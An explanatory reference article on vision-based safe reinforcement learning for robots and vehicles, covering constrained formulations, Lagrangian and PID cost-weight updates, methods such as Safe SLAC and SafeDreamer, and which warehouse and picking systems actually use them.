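# Real-world uses of vision-based safe reinforcement learning in robots and autonomous vehicles

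## What is vision-based safe reinforcement learning, and what counts as using it?

Vision-based safe reinforcement learning trains a machine to do a job from camera images while keeping within stated safety limits. The machine may be a warehouse vehicle, a drone, a car, a walking robot or a robot arm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) defines reinforcement learning (RL) as learning through trial and error to act in a way that collects the most reward. "Safe" means the machine must also keep a second quantity below a limit, and "vision-based" means it must judge its situation from images. A robot that has a camera and learns by RL doesn't necessarily qualify.

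### Reward, cost and budget

A hypothetical warehouse cart carries boxes from shelves to packing tables in an area where people also walk. It has one forward-facing camera. Several times a second, a neural network takes in the latest image and outputs a speed and a steering angle. This network is the policy, the learned rule that turns what the machine observes into an action. At first its outputs are close to random. Each completed delivery earns a reward of 1, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. After enough attempts, the cart delivers boxes even though nobody has written a rule for how to steer.

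The reward alone doesn't penalize the cart for getting close to people, so if a shortcut past the packing tables saves time, the cart will tend to learn to take it. The designers therefore keep a separate count, called the cost, which goes up by 1 each time the cart comes within a metre of a person (a breach). They also set a cost budget, which limits how much cost the policy may accumulate, usually as an average per episode (one run of the task, here one shift).

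The standard way to write this down is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a book of 1999. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a suite of simulated safety tasks, use it in this form:

maximise over π:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

- π is the policy, the only thing that training can change.
- sₜ is the state at time step t: where the cart, the boxes and the people are, and how fast they move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.
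- aₜ is the action at that step, a speed and a steering angle.
- r is the reward and c the cost of taking that action in that state.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards and costs count for less.
- E is the expected value, the average over all the ways an episode could turn out.
- d is the cost budget.

Researchers often train on the discounted sums but report undiscounted totals. In CRAX, for instance, a policy counts as safe if its undiscounted cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. The cart's figures below are also undiscounted.

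### What the camera misses

The formula assumes that the policy has access to the full state, but a camera captures only part of it. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of safety tasks inside the video game Doom, gives the learner a first-person picture with a 90-degree horizontal field of view, which leaves out whatever lies to the side or behind. This limitation is called partial observability, and a view from a camera on the machine is called egocentric. Adding a set of possible observations and a function for how likely each observation is in each state makes the problem a constrained *partially observable* Markov decision process. Tang and colleagues note that robot learning problems are typically partially observable.

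The cost still depends on the true state. If a worker steps out from behind a rack, the cart commits a breach even if she never appeared in an image. A good policy therefore has to slow down at blind corners and keep track of who was just in the aisle. The network in HASARD has a recurrent layer for memory, which carries information from one image to the next.

Working from images also makes learning harder. Tomilin and colleagues trained four algorithms on CRAX tasks twice, once from numerical readings of the machine's body and surroundings and once from images of 64 by 64 pixels. On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned anything useful from images. On the other three, every algorithm earned less reward from the on-board camera than from the readings, and the budget was harder to meet. A safety result for a robot that steers by exact coordinates is therefore weak evidence about one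 that steers by camera.

### Why an average does not protect a single shift

Suppose the cart has two routes. The fast one gives 50 deliveries and 50 breaches per shift, and the slow one gives 38 deliveries and 5 breaches. The warehouse allows an average of at most 20 breaches per shift.

If the cart takes the fast route in a share p of its shifts, it averages 38 + 12p deliveries and 5 + 45p breaches per shift. The limit of 20 breaches on average allows p to be at most one third. Deliveries increase with p, so the best policy under the formula takes the fast route in one third of shifts. It averages 42 deliveries and 20 breaches, but a third of its shifts have 50 breaches each. A designer who solves the stated problem perfectly will get these bad shifts. Other ways of wording the limit lead to different behaviour.

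| Limit on breaches | Shifts on the fast route | Average deliveries | Average breaches | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| At most 20 on average | 1 in 3 | 42 | 20 | 50 |
| At most 1 shift in 20 may exceed 20 | 1 in 20 | 38.6 | 7.25 | 50 |
| No shift may exceed 20 | none | 38 | 5 | 5 |
| No breach at all | neither route qualifies | – | – | – |

A limit on the average therefore does not bound any single run. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), using a maximum temperature in a chemical process as its example, describes the CMDP guarantee as only statistical, since individual violations remain possible. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, calls the limit on expected cost a "soft statistical statement" and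 notes that a policy can satisfy it and still take isolated unsafe actions.

The average does restrict how often bad runs can happen. With an average of 20 breaches per shift, at most 40% of shifts can reach 50, because those shifts alone would use up the whole allowance. A budget below one also limits how many shifts can have any breach at all. An average of 0.05, for example, means that at least 95 shifts in 100 have none. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the general rule that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to limit the probability of any violation during an episode, but training directly on that limit tended to stall, possibly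 because the signal was so sparse. They instead trained on a strict limit on average cost, which implies the limit on probability. The implication is exact when there is no discounting.

Wachi and colleagues count seven common ways to state a safety constraint. Some limit the expected total cost, as the CMDP above does. Others require the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1. Still others require the cost at every step to stay within a limit with probability 1, and that limit can change over time, as the speed limit does for a car driving along a road.

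For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish soft constraints, which allow some cost within a budget, from hard constraints, which allow none. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) adds a middle level, at which the robot satisfies the constraint with a given probability. Tomashevskiy uses "hard" for any check on each separate action, even one whose threshold is above zero.

Hard limits are difficult to learn under. In the hard version of the HASARD tasks, a violation ends the episode or wipes out most of the progress. In one task, the learner must collect health items and avoid harmful ones. A standard safe RL algorithm scored about 36 under the soft limit but only 0.01 under the hard limit, where it learned to do almost nothing and still occasionally broke the limit. The same happened on most of the other tasks, except for a descent into a cave, which the algorithm managed almost without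 falling. Tomilin and colleagues think the choice of limit depends on the job, because a car among unpredictable pedestrians can only make unsafe events as rare as possible, while controlling a nuclear reactor leaves no margin for error.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

A robot may be safe during training, while its policy is still making mistakes, or only after training is finished. Mestres and colleagues observe that standard RL does not guarantee safety at either stage.

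The distinction matters most when a machine learns in the real world. Each training run in HASARD and CRAX took 500 million simulated steps. A real cart taking ten actions a second would need about 19 months of non-stop driving to match that, and its early breaches would involve real people. Tang and colleagues describe this combination of inefficiency and danger as a basic obstacle to RL on robots. The usual workaround is sim-to-real transfer, which means training the policy in simulation and then running it on the real machine. Breaches in simulation harm nobody, but the finished policy's behaviour on the warehouse floor still has to be shown.

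Some researchers do ask for safety throughout training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers problems in which the limit must hold with probability 1 from the start, and its intended uses are planetary exploration and healthcare. Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker but more practical guarantee. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later policy stays within a margin of the limit, and the margin shrinks as each update uses more trial runs. They trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation, then ran them on the real machines without further training. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some of the theorem's conditions, so the proof does not strictly cover the robots.

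A trained policy can become unsafe if its surroundings change. Tomashevskiy gives the example of a following distance that is adequate in light traffic but dangerous in dense traffic. This is one reason engineers add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to danger.

### Four tests for a full case

On these definitions, a real use of vision-based safe RL has to pass four tests:

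1. **Images feed the learned policy.** They may reach it directly or after a network has compressed them. A camera that serves only a separate emergency stop does not count.
2. **RL trained the policy.** A policy that only imitates recorded human driving fails, however well it drives.
3. **Safety enters explicitly,** as a cost, a constraint or a learned estimate of danger, and not only as a penalty in the reward.
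4. **The policy runs on a real machine.**

This reference uses its own tests, not an industry standard, to judge the cases in later sections. HASARD is strong work but falls short of these tests. It has images, RL and an explicit budget, but its learners exist only in a game, and the paper says that an agent that excels there would be nowhere near capable of driving a car or assisting a person.

The third test is the most open to dispute, because a penalty can look like a constraint. Suppose the cart's designers drop the budget and instead subtract a fixed weight w from the reward for every breach. The fast route is then worth 50 − 50w and the slow one 38 − 5w. The cart always takes the fast route, with 50 breaches a shift, if w is below about 0.27, and always takes the slow route, with 5 breaches, if w is above that. No weight gets it to 20 breaches a shift, except the exact value at which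 the two routes are worth the same.

Tomilin and colleagues saw a similar jump in HASARD. In the cave task, raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 1 reduced the average cost from 399 to about 2. In the health-item task, a weight of 1 left a cost of about 6, and a weight of 2 cut the reward to nothing. They conclude that manual tuning can find many compromises between reward and cost but cannot meet a budget set in advance. Lagrangian methods also subtract cost from reward, but they pass the third test because they adjust the weight during training until the policy meets a stated budget.

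When Mestres and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to squat without dropping below a set height, however, ordinary RL with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as their constrained method and performed about as well. But the right penalty weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no way to know it beforehand. On their drone task, larger penalties made training unstable. So a robot that fails the third test may be just as safe as one that passes, but it has no stated limit against which anyone could check its behaviour.

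The four tests are a poor guide to how mature a system is, so this report also assigns each later case one of three stages. *Laboratory* means the developers ran the machine in rooms or on tracks they controlled. *Field trial* means it worked in the kind of place it was meant for, under their supervision or within set bounds. *Commercial service* means customers rely on it. Tang and colleagues used a finer, six-level scale, from simulation only (level 0) through two levels of laboratory testing and two of real-world operation to commercial products (level 5). They warn that such grades are partly subjective, since many papers describe only a single real-world trial.

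The stage describes the learned policy rather than the product around it. According to Tang and colleagues, ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had all reported by 2024 that they used deep RL (RL with large neural networks) in controlling their four-legged robots. This is evidence for the second and fourth tests, but it doesn't show that the policy received images or that anyone gave it an explicit safety limit.

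## How does a robot learn to keep within a limit that it must judge from images?

The simulator tracks the exact position of everyone around the warehouse cart and can count every breach of the one-metre limit, but the policy receives only images. During training, the policy must learn which images tend to come before a breach and how much reward to give up to avoid one.

### One training step

The cart goes through this cycle several times per simulated second:

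1. **Image.** The camera delivers a picture. At 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, a common size in this research, that is 12,288 numbers.
2. **Encoder.** A neural network compresses the picture into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state. Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, use 232 numbers.
3. **Memory.** The network combines the new picture with the previous latent state and the last action.
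4. **Action.** The policy turns the latent state into a speed and a steering angle.
5. **Reward and cost.** The simulator moves the cart and the people, then uses their true positions to return the reward and the cost as two separate numbers.
6. **Update.** The algorithm stores the step and regularly uses batches of stored steps to adjust the networks. Actions that lead to more reward and less cost become more likely.

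The finished policy needs only the first four steps. But a cart that learns in a real warehouse has no simulator to perform step 5, so something else has to measure the cost. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, assume a "safety detector" that reports each violation, and suggest that it might combine several types of sensor. A robot that steers by camera may therefore need better sensors during training than afterwards.

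### What makes images harder than coordinates

Objects can be hidden from a robot's camera. In a simulated task called PointPush1, a robot must push a box to a goal while avoiding hazards, but the box blocks the camera. The policy that Hogewind and colleagues trained stayed safe but made little progress on the task, while older algorithms with direct sensor readings earned far more reward. Zhan and colleagues had the same problem with a different method.

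A single image also doesn't show distances directly. The cart's limit is one metre, but a small object nearby and a large one far away can cover the same pixels. The network has to work out distance from familiar sizes or from how the picture changes as the cart moves. Some earlier methods avoided this difficulty by using depth measurements or a known model of the robot's motion.

Finally, most pixels are irrelevant to the limit. If the cart's camera has a 90-degree field of view both horizontally and vertically, a person standing ten metres away covers about 9 of the 4,096 pixels, or 0.2% of the image. Many methods train the encoder by having a second network rebuild the image from the latent state, and a rebuilt image without that person would score almost as well as a perfect one. This is a good reason to make the latent state predict the cost as well as the image, as all three image-based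 methods below do.

### How the weight on cost finds its level

Lagrangian methods adjust w, the weight on cost, by this rule during training:

w ← max(0, w + η × (C − d))

- C is the cost measured in the latest round of training, averaged over episodes.
- d is the budget.
- η is the step size, a small positive number.

The penalty weight grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks while the policy stays under it. The weight never falls below zero, because a negative weight would reward violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the weight a "learned price" of violating the constraint.

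The cart's fast route beats the slow one only while 50 − 50w exceeds 38 − 5w, so the policy switches routes when the weight w is about 0.27. With a budget of 20 breaches, the weight should settle at that value and the cart should take the fast route in a third of its shifts, but the plain update doesn't achieve this.

This happens because a network changes its behaviour gradually, so the policy lags behind the weight. In a small example, p is the share of shifts on the fast route and starts at 1, while the weight w starts at 0. In each round, w rises by 0.002 for every breach over the budget or falls by 0.002 for every breach under it. Then p changes by 0.01 × (12 − 45w), staying between 0 and 1. The two right-hand columns add a correction explained below.

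| Round | Breaches, plain update | Weight | Breaches, with correction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 50 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.30 | 29 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 36 | 0.54 | 23 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 7 | 0.52 | 21 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.37 | 21 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.12 | 20 | 0.27 |
| 40 | 35 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.27 |

Under the plain update, the weight passes 0.27 in round 5, while the cart is still taking the fast route every time. Breaches stay above budget for another seven rounds, which pushes the weight to 0.56, about twice what it should be. The cart then stops taking the fast route, the weight falls, and breaches rise above the budget again. Breaches keep swinging between about 5 and 35 until training ends, so the safety of the finished policy depends on when the engineers stop.

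Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The plain update is an integral controller, meaning that it responds to the accumulated total of past errors, and a badly tuned integral controller typically oscillates with the error and the response a quarter of a cycle apart. Their remedy was the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool of industrial control:

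w = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × ∂)

- Δ is the latest cost minus the budget.
- I is the running total of Δ, which also never falls below zero.
- ∂ is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell.
- K_P, K_I and K_D are constants that set the strength of each term.

The proportional term acts at once. In the table, where K_P is 0.02 and K_D is zero, it raises the weight to 0.66 in the first round and lowers it as breaches fall. The cost then approaches 20 without falling below it. The derivative term raises the weight whenever the cost is rising, even if the cost is still under budget, so it can prevent an overshoot. The integral term is still needed because it holds the weight at 0.27 once the error is gone. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the plain update.

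Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot crosses an open floor to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. With the plain update, the cost overshot its limit or oscillated in most tasks. On a button-pressing task for a four-legged robot with 12 joints, the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried. A much larger step size also removed the oscillations, but the weight jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Their robots used coarse distance readings like those of a laser scanner, not images, but the rule uses only the total cost of an episode, so it works the same way with a camera.

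Even when PID control holds the average at the budget, the cart still has 50 breaches in a third of its shifts.

Researchers were still working on the oscillation in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that also estimates and cancels outside disturbances, and treats the plain and PID updates as special cases of this method. It was tested only in simulation. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) observe that, for a fixed policy, the exact best weight under the usual formula is all-or-nothing. They propose a rule that responds more gradually, and report that the average cost met the budget in all six of their test settings.

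*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to set a different weight for each state. A cart could then penalize breaches heavily near blind corners and lightly in an empty aisle. However, such a network makes the oscillation worse and can spread a high weight from a hazard to safe places beside it. To correct this, the paper proposes an extra quadratic penalty that responds immediately to a violation.

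### Safe SLAC: a critic that predicts future cost

Hogewind and colleagues built Safe SLAC on the Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic, an existing algorithm for learning from images. Safe SLAC trains several networks together. One infers the latent state from the images and predicts the next image, the next reward and whether the next step will incur a cost. Two others, the reward critic and the safety critic, estimate the long-run reward and the long-run cost of taking an action in a given latent state.

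The policy learns to prefer actions with a high value of

(estimated future reward) − w × (estimated future cost),

plus a small bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. Suppose the cart approaches a blind corner when w is 0.27, and the safety critic expects full speed to cause 0.4 more breaches than crawling. Full speed is then worth choosing only if it adds at least 0.11 deliveries. The safety critic also looks further ahead than the reward critic. An event 200 steps away keeps 37% of its weight if it is a cost, but only 13% if it is a reward.

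All of this shapes the policy during training. Once the robot is running, the policy outputs actions without any check by the safety critic.

Hogewind and colleagues found the critic's estimates so biased that using them to update the weight on risk prevented the robots from learning safe policies. They instead updated the weight using the actual cost counted in each training episode. The policy still learns from the critic which actions are riskier than others.

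Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on six Safety Gym tasks with a first-person camera, a safety budget of 25 per episode and three random seeds per task. After one million simulated steps, or two million on a harder task, the policies were within budget on almost all of the tasks. The exception was a four-legged robot, which earned far more reward than under any rival method but went slightly over budget. Tripling the step size for updating the weight made the robot much safer but reduced its reward somewhat. Safety therefore depended on a setting that someone had to tune by hand. PID control addresses this weakness, and Hogewind and colleagues name it as future work.

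Safe SLAC also trains fairly quickly. A million steps on one task took 10 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA, an earlier image-based method, on the same hardware. But the training isn't safe, because it begins with 60,000 steps of random actions, which would be unacceptable for a real cart moving among people.

### SafeDreamer: trying out actions in a world model

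A world model learns to predict what will happen next. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) describes its three usual parts: an encoder, a model that predicts the next latent state, and a decoder that turns latent states back into images or other quantities. Safe SLAC uses such a model only to supply a compact state. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses its model to try out actions by predicting their consequences instead of carrying them out.

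One version of SafeDreamer plans afresh at every decision:

1. It draws 500 candidate sequences of 15 actions each.
2. The world model predicts the rewards and costs of every sequence.
3. The planner scales each predicted cost up to a full episode and marks the sequences that stay under budget.
4. If enough sequences are under budget, it keeps those with the most reward. Otherwise, it keeps those with the least cost.
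5. It draws new candidates close to the ones it kept, and goes through six such rounds in all.
6. The robot carries out only the first action of the result, and the process starts again with the next image.

The planner therefore applies the limit while the robot is running, unlike in Safe SLAC, but it can't account for a danger more than 15 actions away. A second version adds a critic that estimates later costs, with a PID-controlled weight. Because the planner's search may be too slow for a fast-moving robot, a third version trains an ordinary policy network to choose actions without it. This network learns from sequences that the world model predicts, again with a weight on cost.

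Huang and colleagues set the budget at 2 per episode instead of the usual 25. With a budget of zero, no plan would have qualified, because the cost model tends to predict a small positive cost even where there is no danger.

On five image-based tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, the version with a policy network earned about as much reward as LAMBDA and scored 94.3% lower on the benchmark's measure of unsafe behavior. The planner earned more reward on a task with moving obstacles. On a box-pushing task, the policy network learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box, which let it push faster. The planner had trouble finding this technique. These robots had front and rear cameras, so they could see more of their surroundings than robots with a single camera.

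Huang and colleagues also tested the policy-network version in three driving simulators. In two of them, they compared it with DreamerV3, which has no safety limit and is the algorithm that SafeDreamer extends. In MetaDrive, they compared it with a version of PPO, a standard RL algorithm, that had safety built into its reward.

| Simulator | What counts as cost | Method | Result | Cost per episode |
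|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | collisions, leaving the road | SafeDreamer | arrived in 100% of runs | 2.2 |
| | | PPO with shaped reward | arrived in 72% of runs | 14.1 |
| Car-Racing | wheel skids | SafeDreamer | reward 763 | 0.04 |
| | | DreamerV3 | reward 775 | 580 |
| FormulaOne | hitting barriers and fences | SafeDreamer | reward 25.3 | 0.43 |
| | | DreamerV3 | reward 32.2 | 56.4 |

Avoiding skids reduced the reward by less than 2%, while avoiding barriers reduced it by about a fifth. The MetaDrive result is weaker than it looks because it comes from ten test runs on the same road that the car had trained on, with only the positions of the vehicles changed, and the car had numerical readings as well as its camera. The Car-Racing view is from directly above, which no camera on a car could provide.

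The method's safety depends on how accurate its predictions are. Huang and colleagues varied the world model and found that the size of the latent state and the training signal for rebuilding images both had a large effect on how far the cost fell.

Later work extends the approach to other data and larger models. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy inside a DreamerV3 world model. The world model learns from a fixed set of recorded drives and predicts safety along with the next view. Learning from recordings avoids new risky driving, but the model has little information about situations that the recordings lack. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video-predicting world model to train vision-language-action models, which are large models that turn images and a verbal instruction into robot actions.

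### A barrier on the latent state

Zhan and colleagues consider a budget too lenient and want the robot to avoid every unsafe state. Control engineers do this with a barrier function, which gives safe states a positive score and unsafe states a negative one. A controller that never lets a positive score turn negative keeps the robot in the safe region. The classical version requires a known model of the machine and a known map of the hazards, whereas Zhan and colleagues learn a substitute from images.

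They first train a world model with an additional network that predicts whether a latent state is safe. Then they train a score B so that, for a latent state z and the expected next state z′:

- B(z) > 0 if z is safe
- B(z) < 0 if z is unsafe
- B(z′) − B(z) + αB(z′) > 0 at every step

The third condition limits how fast the robot may approach danger. In the simplest case, α is a positive constant, and the condition becomes B(z′) > B(z)/(1 + α). If α is 0.25, a score of 1 must stay above 0.8 after one step and above 0.64 after two. The score can shrink towards zero but cannot cross it. If the robot is already in danger, with a score of −1, the condition requires a score above −0.8 at the next step, which steers the robot back towards safety.

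During training, each broken condition adds a penalty to the policy's objective. The penalty changes the policy itself because the next state's score depends on the action the policy chose. The cart would be penalized for approaching a blind corner too fast, even before a breach occurred, if the model had learned that breaches often follow such images.

Zhan and colleagues used the same six Safety Gym tasks as Hogewind and colleagues, with one million training steps for five of them and two million for the four-legged robot. Their graphs, which don't give exact figures, show a lower final cost than Safe SLAC and LAMBDA on all six tasks. Their method also accumulated less cost during training on all but one. Part of the gap may reflect different aims. A method with a cost budget is not trained to go below it, whereas the barrier penalties apply to every unsafe state.

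Zhan and colleagues call the conditions "barrier-like" because the conditions hold only as far as the networks have learned them, and only for the expected next state. The researchers say that there is no formal guarantee, and that a robot with one forward camera in an unknown place will inevitably violate the limit sometimes.

### Teacher and student

Another approach uses two policies. Engineers first train a teacher policy by RL in simulation, giving it the exact position and speed of the cart, the racks and every person. The teacher learns fast because it has no images to interpret, and the engineers can hold it to a budget with any of the weight updates above. They then train a student policy, which receives only images, to output the actions the teacher would choose.

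The second stage is ordinary supervised learning, with a correct answer for every picture, which makes it much easier than RL from pixels. Engineers usually let the student drive in the simulator while the teacher labels each situation. If the student learned only from the teacher's drives, it would never practise recovering from its own mistakes.

A student trained to imitate a safe teacher can still be unsafe if the teacher has information that the student's camera doesn't capture. Suppose a worker stands behind a certain rack on one pass in ten. The teacher is told when she is there, so it stops on that pass and drives at 1.5 metres per second on the other nine. The student receives only camera images, which look the same on all ten passes. If it is trained to minimise the squared difference from the teacher's speed, it will learn to drive at the average, 1.35 metres per second, on every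 pass, including the one where the worker is there. A robot that relies on a camera should slow down every time, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it always has the information to choose between stopping and driving at full speed.

Engineers can address this problem either by adding a cost for approaching any place the camera can't cover at speed, so that the teacher slows down there as well, or by continuing to train the student by RL, from images and under the original budget. In either case, the student needs to be evaluated separately, because the teacher's cost record is not evidence about the student. Such a student passes the second of the four tests in the previous section, because RL produced the behaviour it copies.

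### Which methods have run on hardware

In the work described here, Safe SLAC, SafeDreamer, the latent barrier and PID control of the weight have results only from simulation. Two projects from 2026 used real machines, but each lacks a different part of a complete demonstration.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a pile of tyres. Their algorithm learns several models of the car's motion and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays within the limit in every model. Where data are scarce, the models' predictions differ, so the car has to be cautious. The car started with a policy trained on recorded drives and then continued learning on the real track. Over three repetitions, it improved its reward while staying within the limit throughout. A version that relied on the average estimate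 had higher costs. However, the proof of safety covers a different kind of model from the neural networks used on the car. The car also had no camera, and a motion-capture system in the room measured its position instead.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) tests a learned safety check on a real robot arm that has to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers trained a Dreamer world model and a learned safety margin on 350 successful and 150 failed attempts, which people had recorded by remote control. The inputs were side, top and wrist camera views and the arm's joint readings. The researchers then replayed motions, including ones that would have failed, to see how many a safety filter could rescue. They did not test a policy that had learned the task by RL.

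In familiar conditions, every filter they compared rescued a significant number of the failing attempts. When they fed the world model delayed images, its predictions were wrong, but a filter designed to react to unfamiliar situations responded too weakly. The researchers suspect this happened because the old images still looked normal. The cart would have the same problem. If it were travelling at 1.5 metres per second and its images were half a second old, it would already have moved 0.75 metres, which is most of its one-metre limit.

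## Where is it used in warehouses and factories?

In warehouses and factories, camera-guided carts can carry goods across floors where people walk, and camera-guided arms can pick, sort, pack or assemble things at a station. By October 2026, robots were doing both jobs for customers, and several developers had trained arms by RL from camera images. None of the robots described below clearly passes all four tests for a full case. The closest are arms that learn within fixed limits on position or force set by their developers.

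| | Carts among people | Arms at a station |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Bring goods to the right place quickly | Pick, sort, pack or assemble items quickly and correctly |
| What the camera must detect | People, including those kneeling or half hidden, racks, other vehicles, dropped goods | The item, its type and where to grip it, the items around it, the container, any hand within reach |
| Speed | Low enough to stop within the visible distance | Low when contact is near |
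| Distance to people | A set gap, such as one metre | Clear of anyone reaching into the workspace |
| Contact force | No contact with people | Enough to hold the item, too little to break it or the arm |
| Load | A heavy load lengthens braking and can tip the cart | Within what the gripper and joints can carry |
| Keep-out zones | Stairs, walkways, loading edges | Everything outside a box around the trays or conveyor |
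| Damaged goods | Toppled or spilled loads | Crushed, torn or dropped items |

A camera can help with most of these limits, but it can't measure force or weight, so robot arms whose work involves touching things tend to have a force sensor as well.

### How far ahead a cart must recognise a person

A cart that detects a person keeps moving at full speed until its computer has processed the image and applied the brakes. It then needs more room to slow down. The total distance is

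d = v × t + v² / (2a)

- v is the cart's speed.
- t is the delay between the image and the start of braking.
- a is the braking rate.

At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the cart travels 0.3 metres before it brakes and 1.125 metres while braking, a total of about 1.4 metres. The camera has to recognise a person from further away than that. Chen (2026), in *How to choose the right perception for mobile robots*, also gives speed, delay and braking as the reason some vehicles need information from well ahead. Chen, who works for a sensor manufacturer, advises engineers to use a sensor's range for the actual targets and lighting instead of the advertised maximum.

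A person who is walking towards the cart at 1.4 metres per second closes part of the gap before the cart has stopped:

| Cart speed (m/s) | Distance needed, person standing still (m) | Distance needed, person walking towards the cart (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

These distances are only enough to prevent contact while the cart is moving. Keeping the one-metre gap from the earlier examples adds a metre to each distance. At 1.5 metres per second, the cart must then recognise a standing person at 2.4 metres and an approaching one at 4.8. If a heavy load reduces the braking rate from 1 to 0.7 metres per second squared, the stopping distance at that speed, without the extra metre, increases from 1.4 to 1.9 metres.

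Corners are a greater difficulty for the cart than image size. Even in a coarse picture of 64 by 64 pixels with a 90-degree view, a standing adult 2.4 metres away covers about 150 pixels. But if a rack hides a worker until she is one metre away, the cart can avoid touching her only if it is travelling at 1.2 metres per second or less. To keep the one-metre gap, it would have to take the corner wide or use another aisle, because whatever its speed, she is already at the limit when she first appears.

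### What steers the carts in service

The stopping formula is simple enough for an engineer to program directly. A conventional planner keeps a map, calculates a route and applies written rules for slowing and stopping, so a cart can stay within its limits without learning by trial and error.

Robust.AI's Carter is a camera-guided cart that works alongside warehouse staff. Inbound Logistics (2026) describes a pilot at ShipLab, a fulfilment company near San Diego, in which Carter moves containers between fulfilment and packing stations. ShipLab plans to add a full fleet if the pilot succeeds. Robust.AI has also agreed to supply 24 Carters to two O'Neill Logistics warehouses, with a start planned for the last quarter of 2026.

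The company calls its automation "AI-driven", but that label would fit a cart that detects people with a model trained on labelled photographs and chooses every movement with a conventional planner. The deployments are evidence that Carter is useful, but they don't show which parts of its driving are learned or whether RL trained any of them.

It is safer to assume that industrial machines use conventional control. In ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?*, Forrester analyst Paul Miller says most physical automation in factories and logistics is not autonomous at all. He says a person controls the machine remotely, or the machine follows detailed instructions with little room to deviate. ITPro also reports that DHL passed 500 million warehouse picks with Locus Robotics mobile robots by June 2024, and it puts Amazon's recent announcements in the same category of well-integrated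 systems. These figures measure how much work the robots did, and a fleet could reach them without a learned policy.

*Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) describes robots from Google and Everyday Robots that sorted waste in office buildings. Although the team set out to use RL at scale, it used older methods for driving. The robots travelled between waste stations using simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a standard technique for tracking a robot's position on a map. The learned policy controlled a robot only when it was in front of the bins.

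### Picking robots that work for customers

Nomagic, a Warsaw-based company, runs a vision-language-action model (VLA) at Brack.Alltron, Switzerland's second-largest e-commerce platform. The model handles situations where the robot would otherwise get stuck and call for help. The company says the model has roughly halved the rate of human interventions caused by the robot (Kahn, 2026, *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*), but without the starting rate it is hard to judge how much help the robots still need.

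Nomagic's accounts of the training point to methods other than RL. *Solving edge cases is solving robotics* describes a model trained on production data and refined with human review. In *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence*, Wulfmeier, Nomagic's chief scientist, lists successful demonstrations, imperfect recordings of the older software at work and targeted simulation as ways to extend the company's models. He also calls large-scale RL decisive for physical skill and says that it "can finally be focused" on the problems that matter, but he doesn't claim that RL was used to train the model at Brack.Alltron. Nomagic (2026) highlighted his RL expertise when it appointed him, but that isn't evidence of how the model was trained. On the public record, this system hasn't passed the second test.

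Nomagic wraps the VLA in its older robot software, a "harness" that catches errors and enforces safety. The company concedes that the VLA doesn't reach 99.9% success on its own. Nomagic's robots make two million successful picks a month for the fashion retailer Zalando alone. In two million attempts, an 80% success rate would mean 400,000 failures, compared with 2,000 at 99.9%.

Wulfmeier and Nomagic's chief executive both told Kahn that they expect stronger models to make parts of the harness unnecessary. If engineers remove a part that enforces a safety limit, they will need to show that the model stays within the limit without it.

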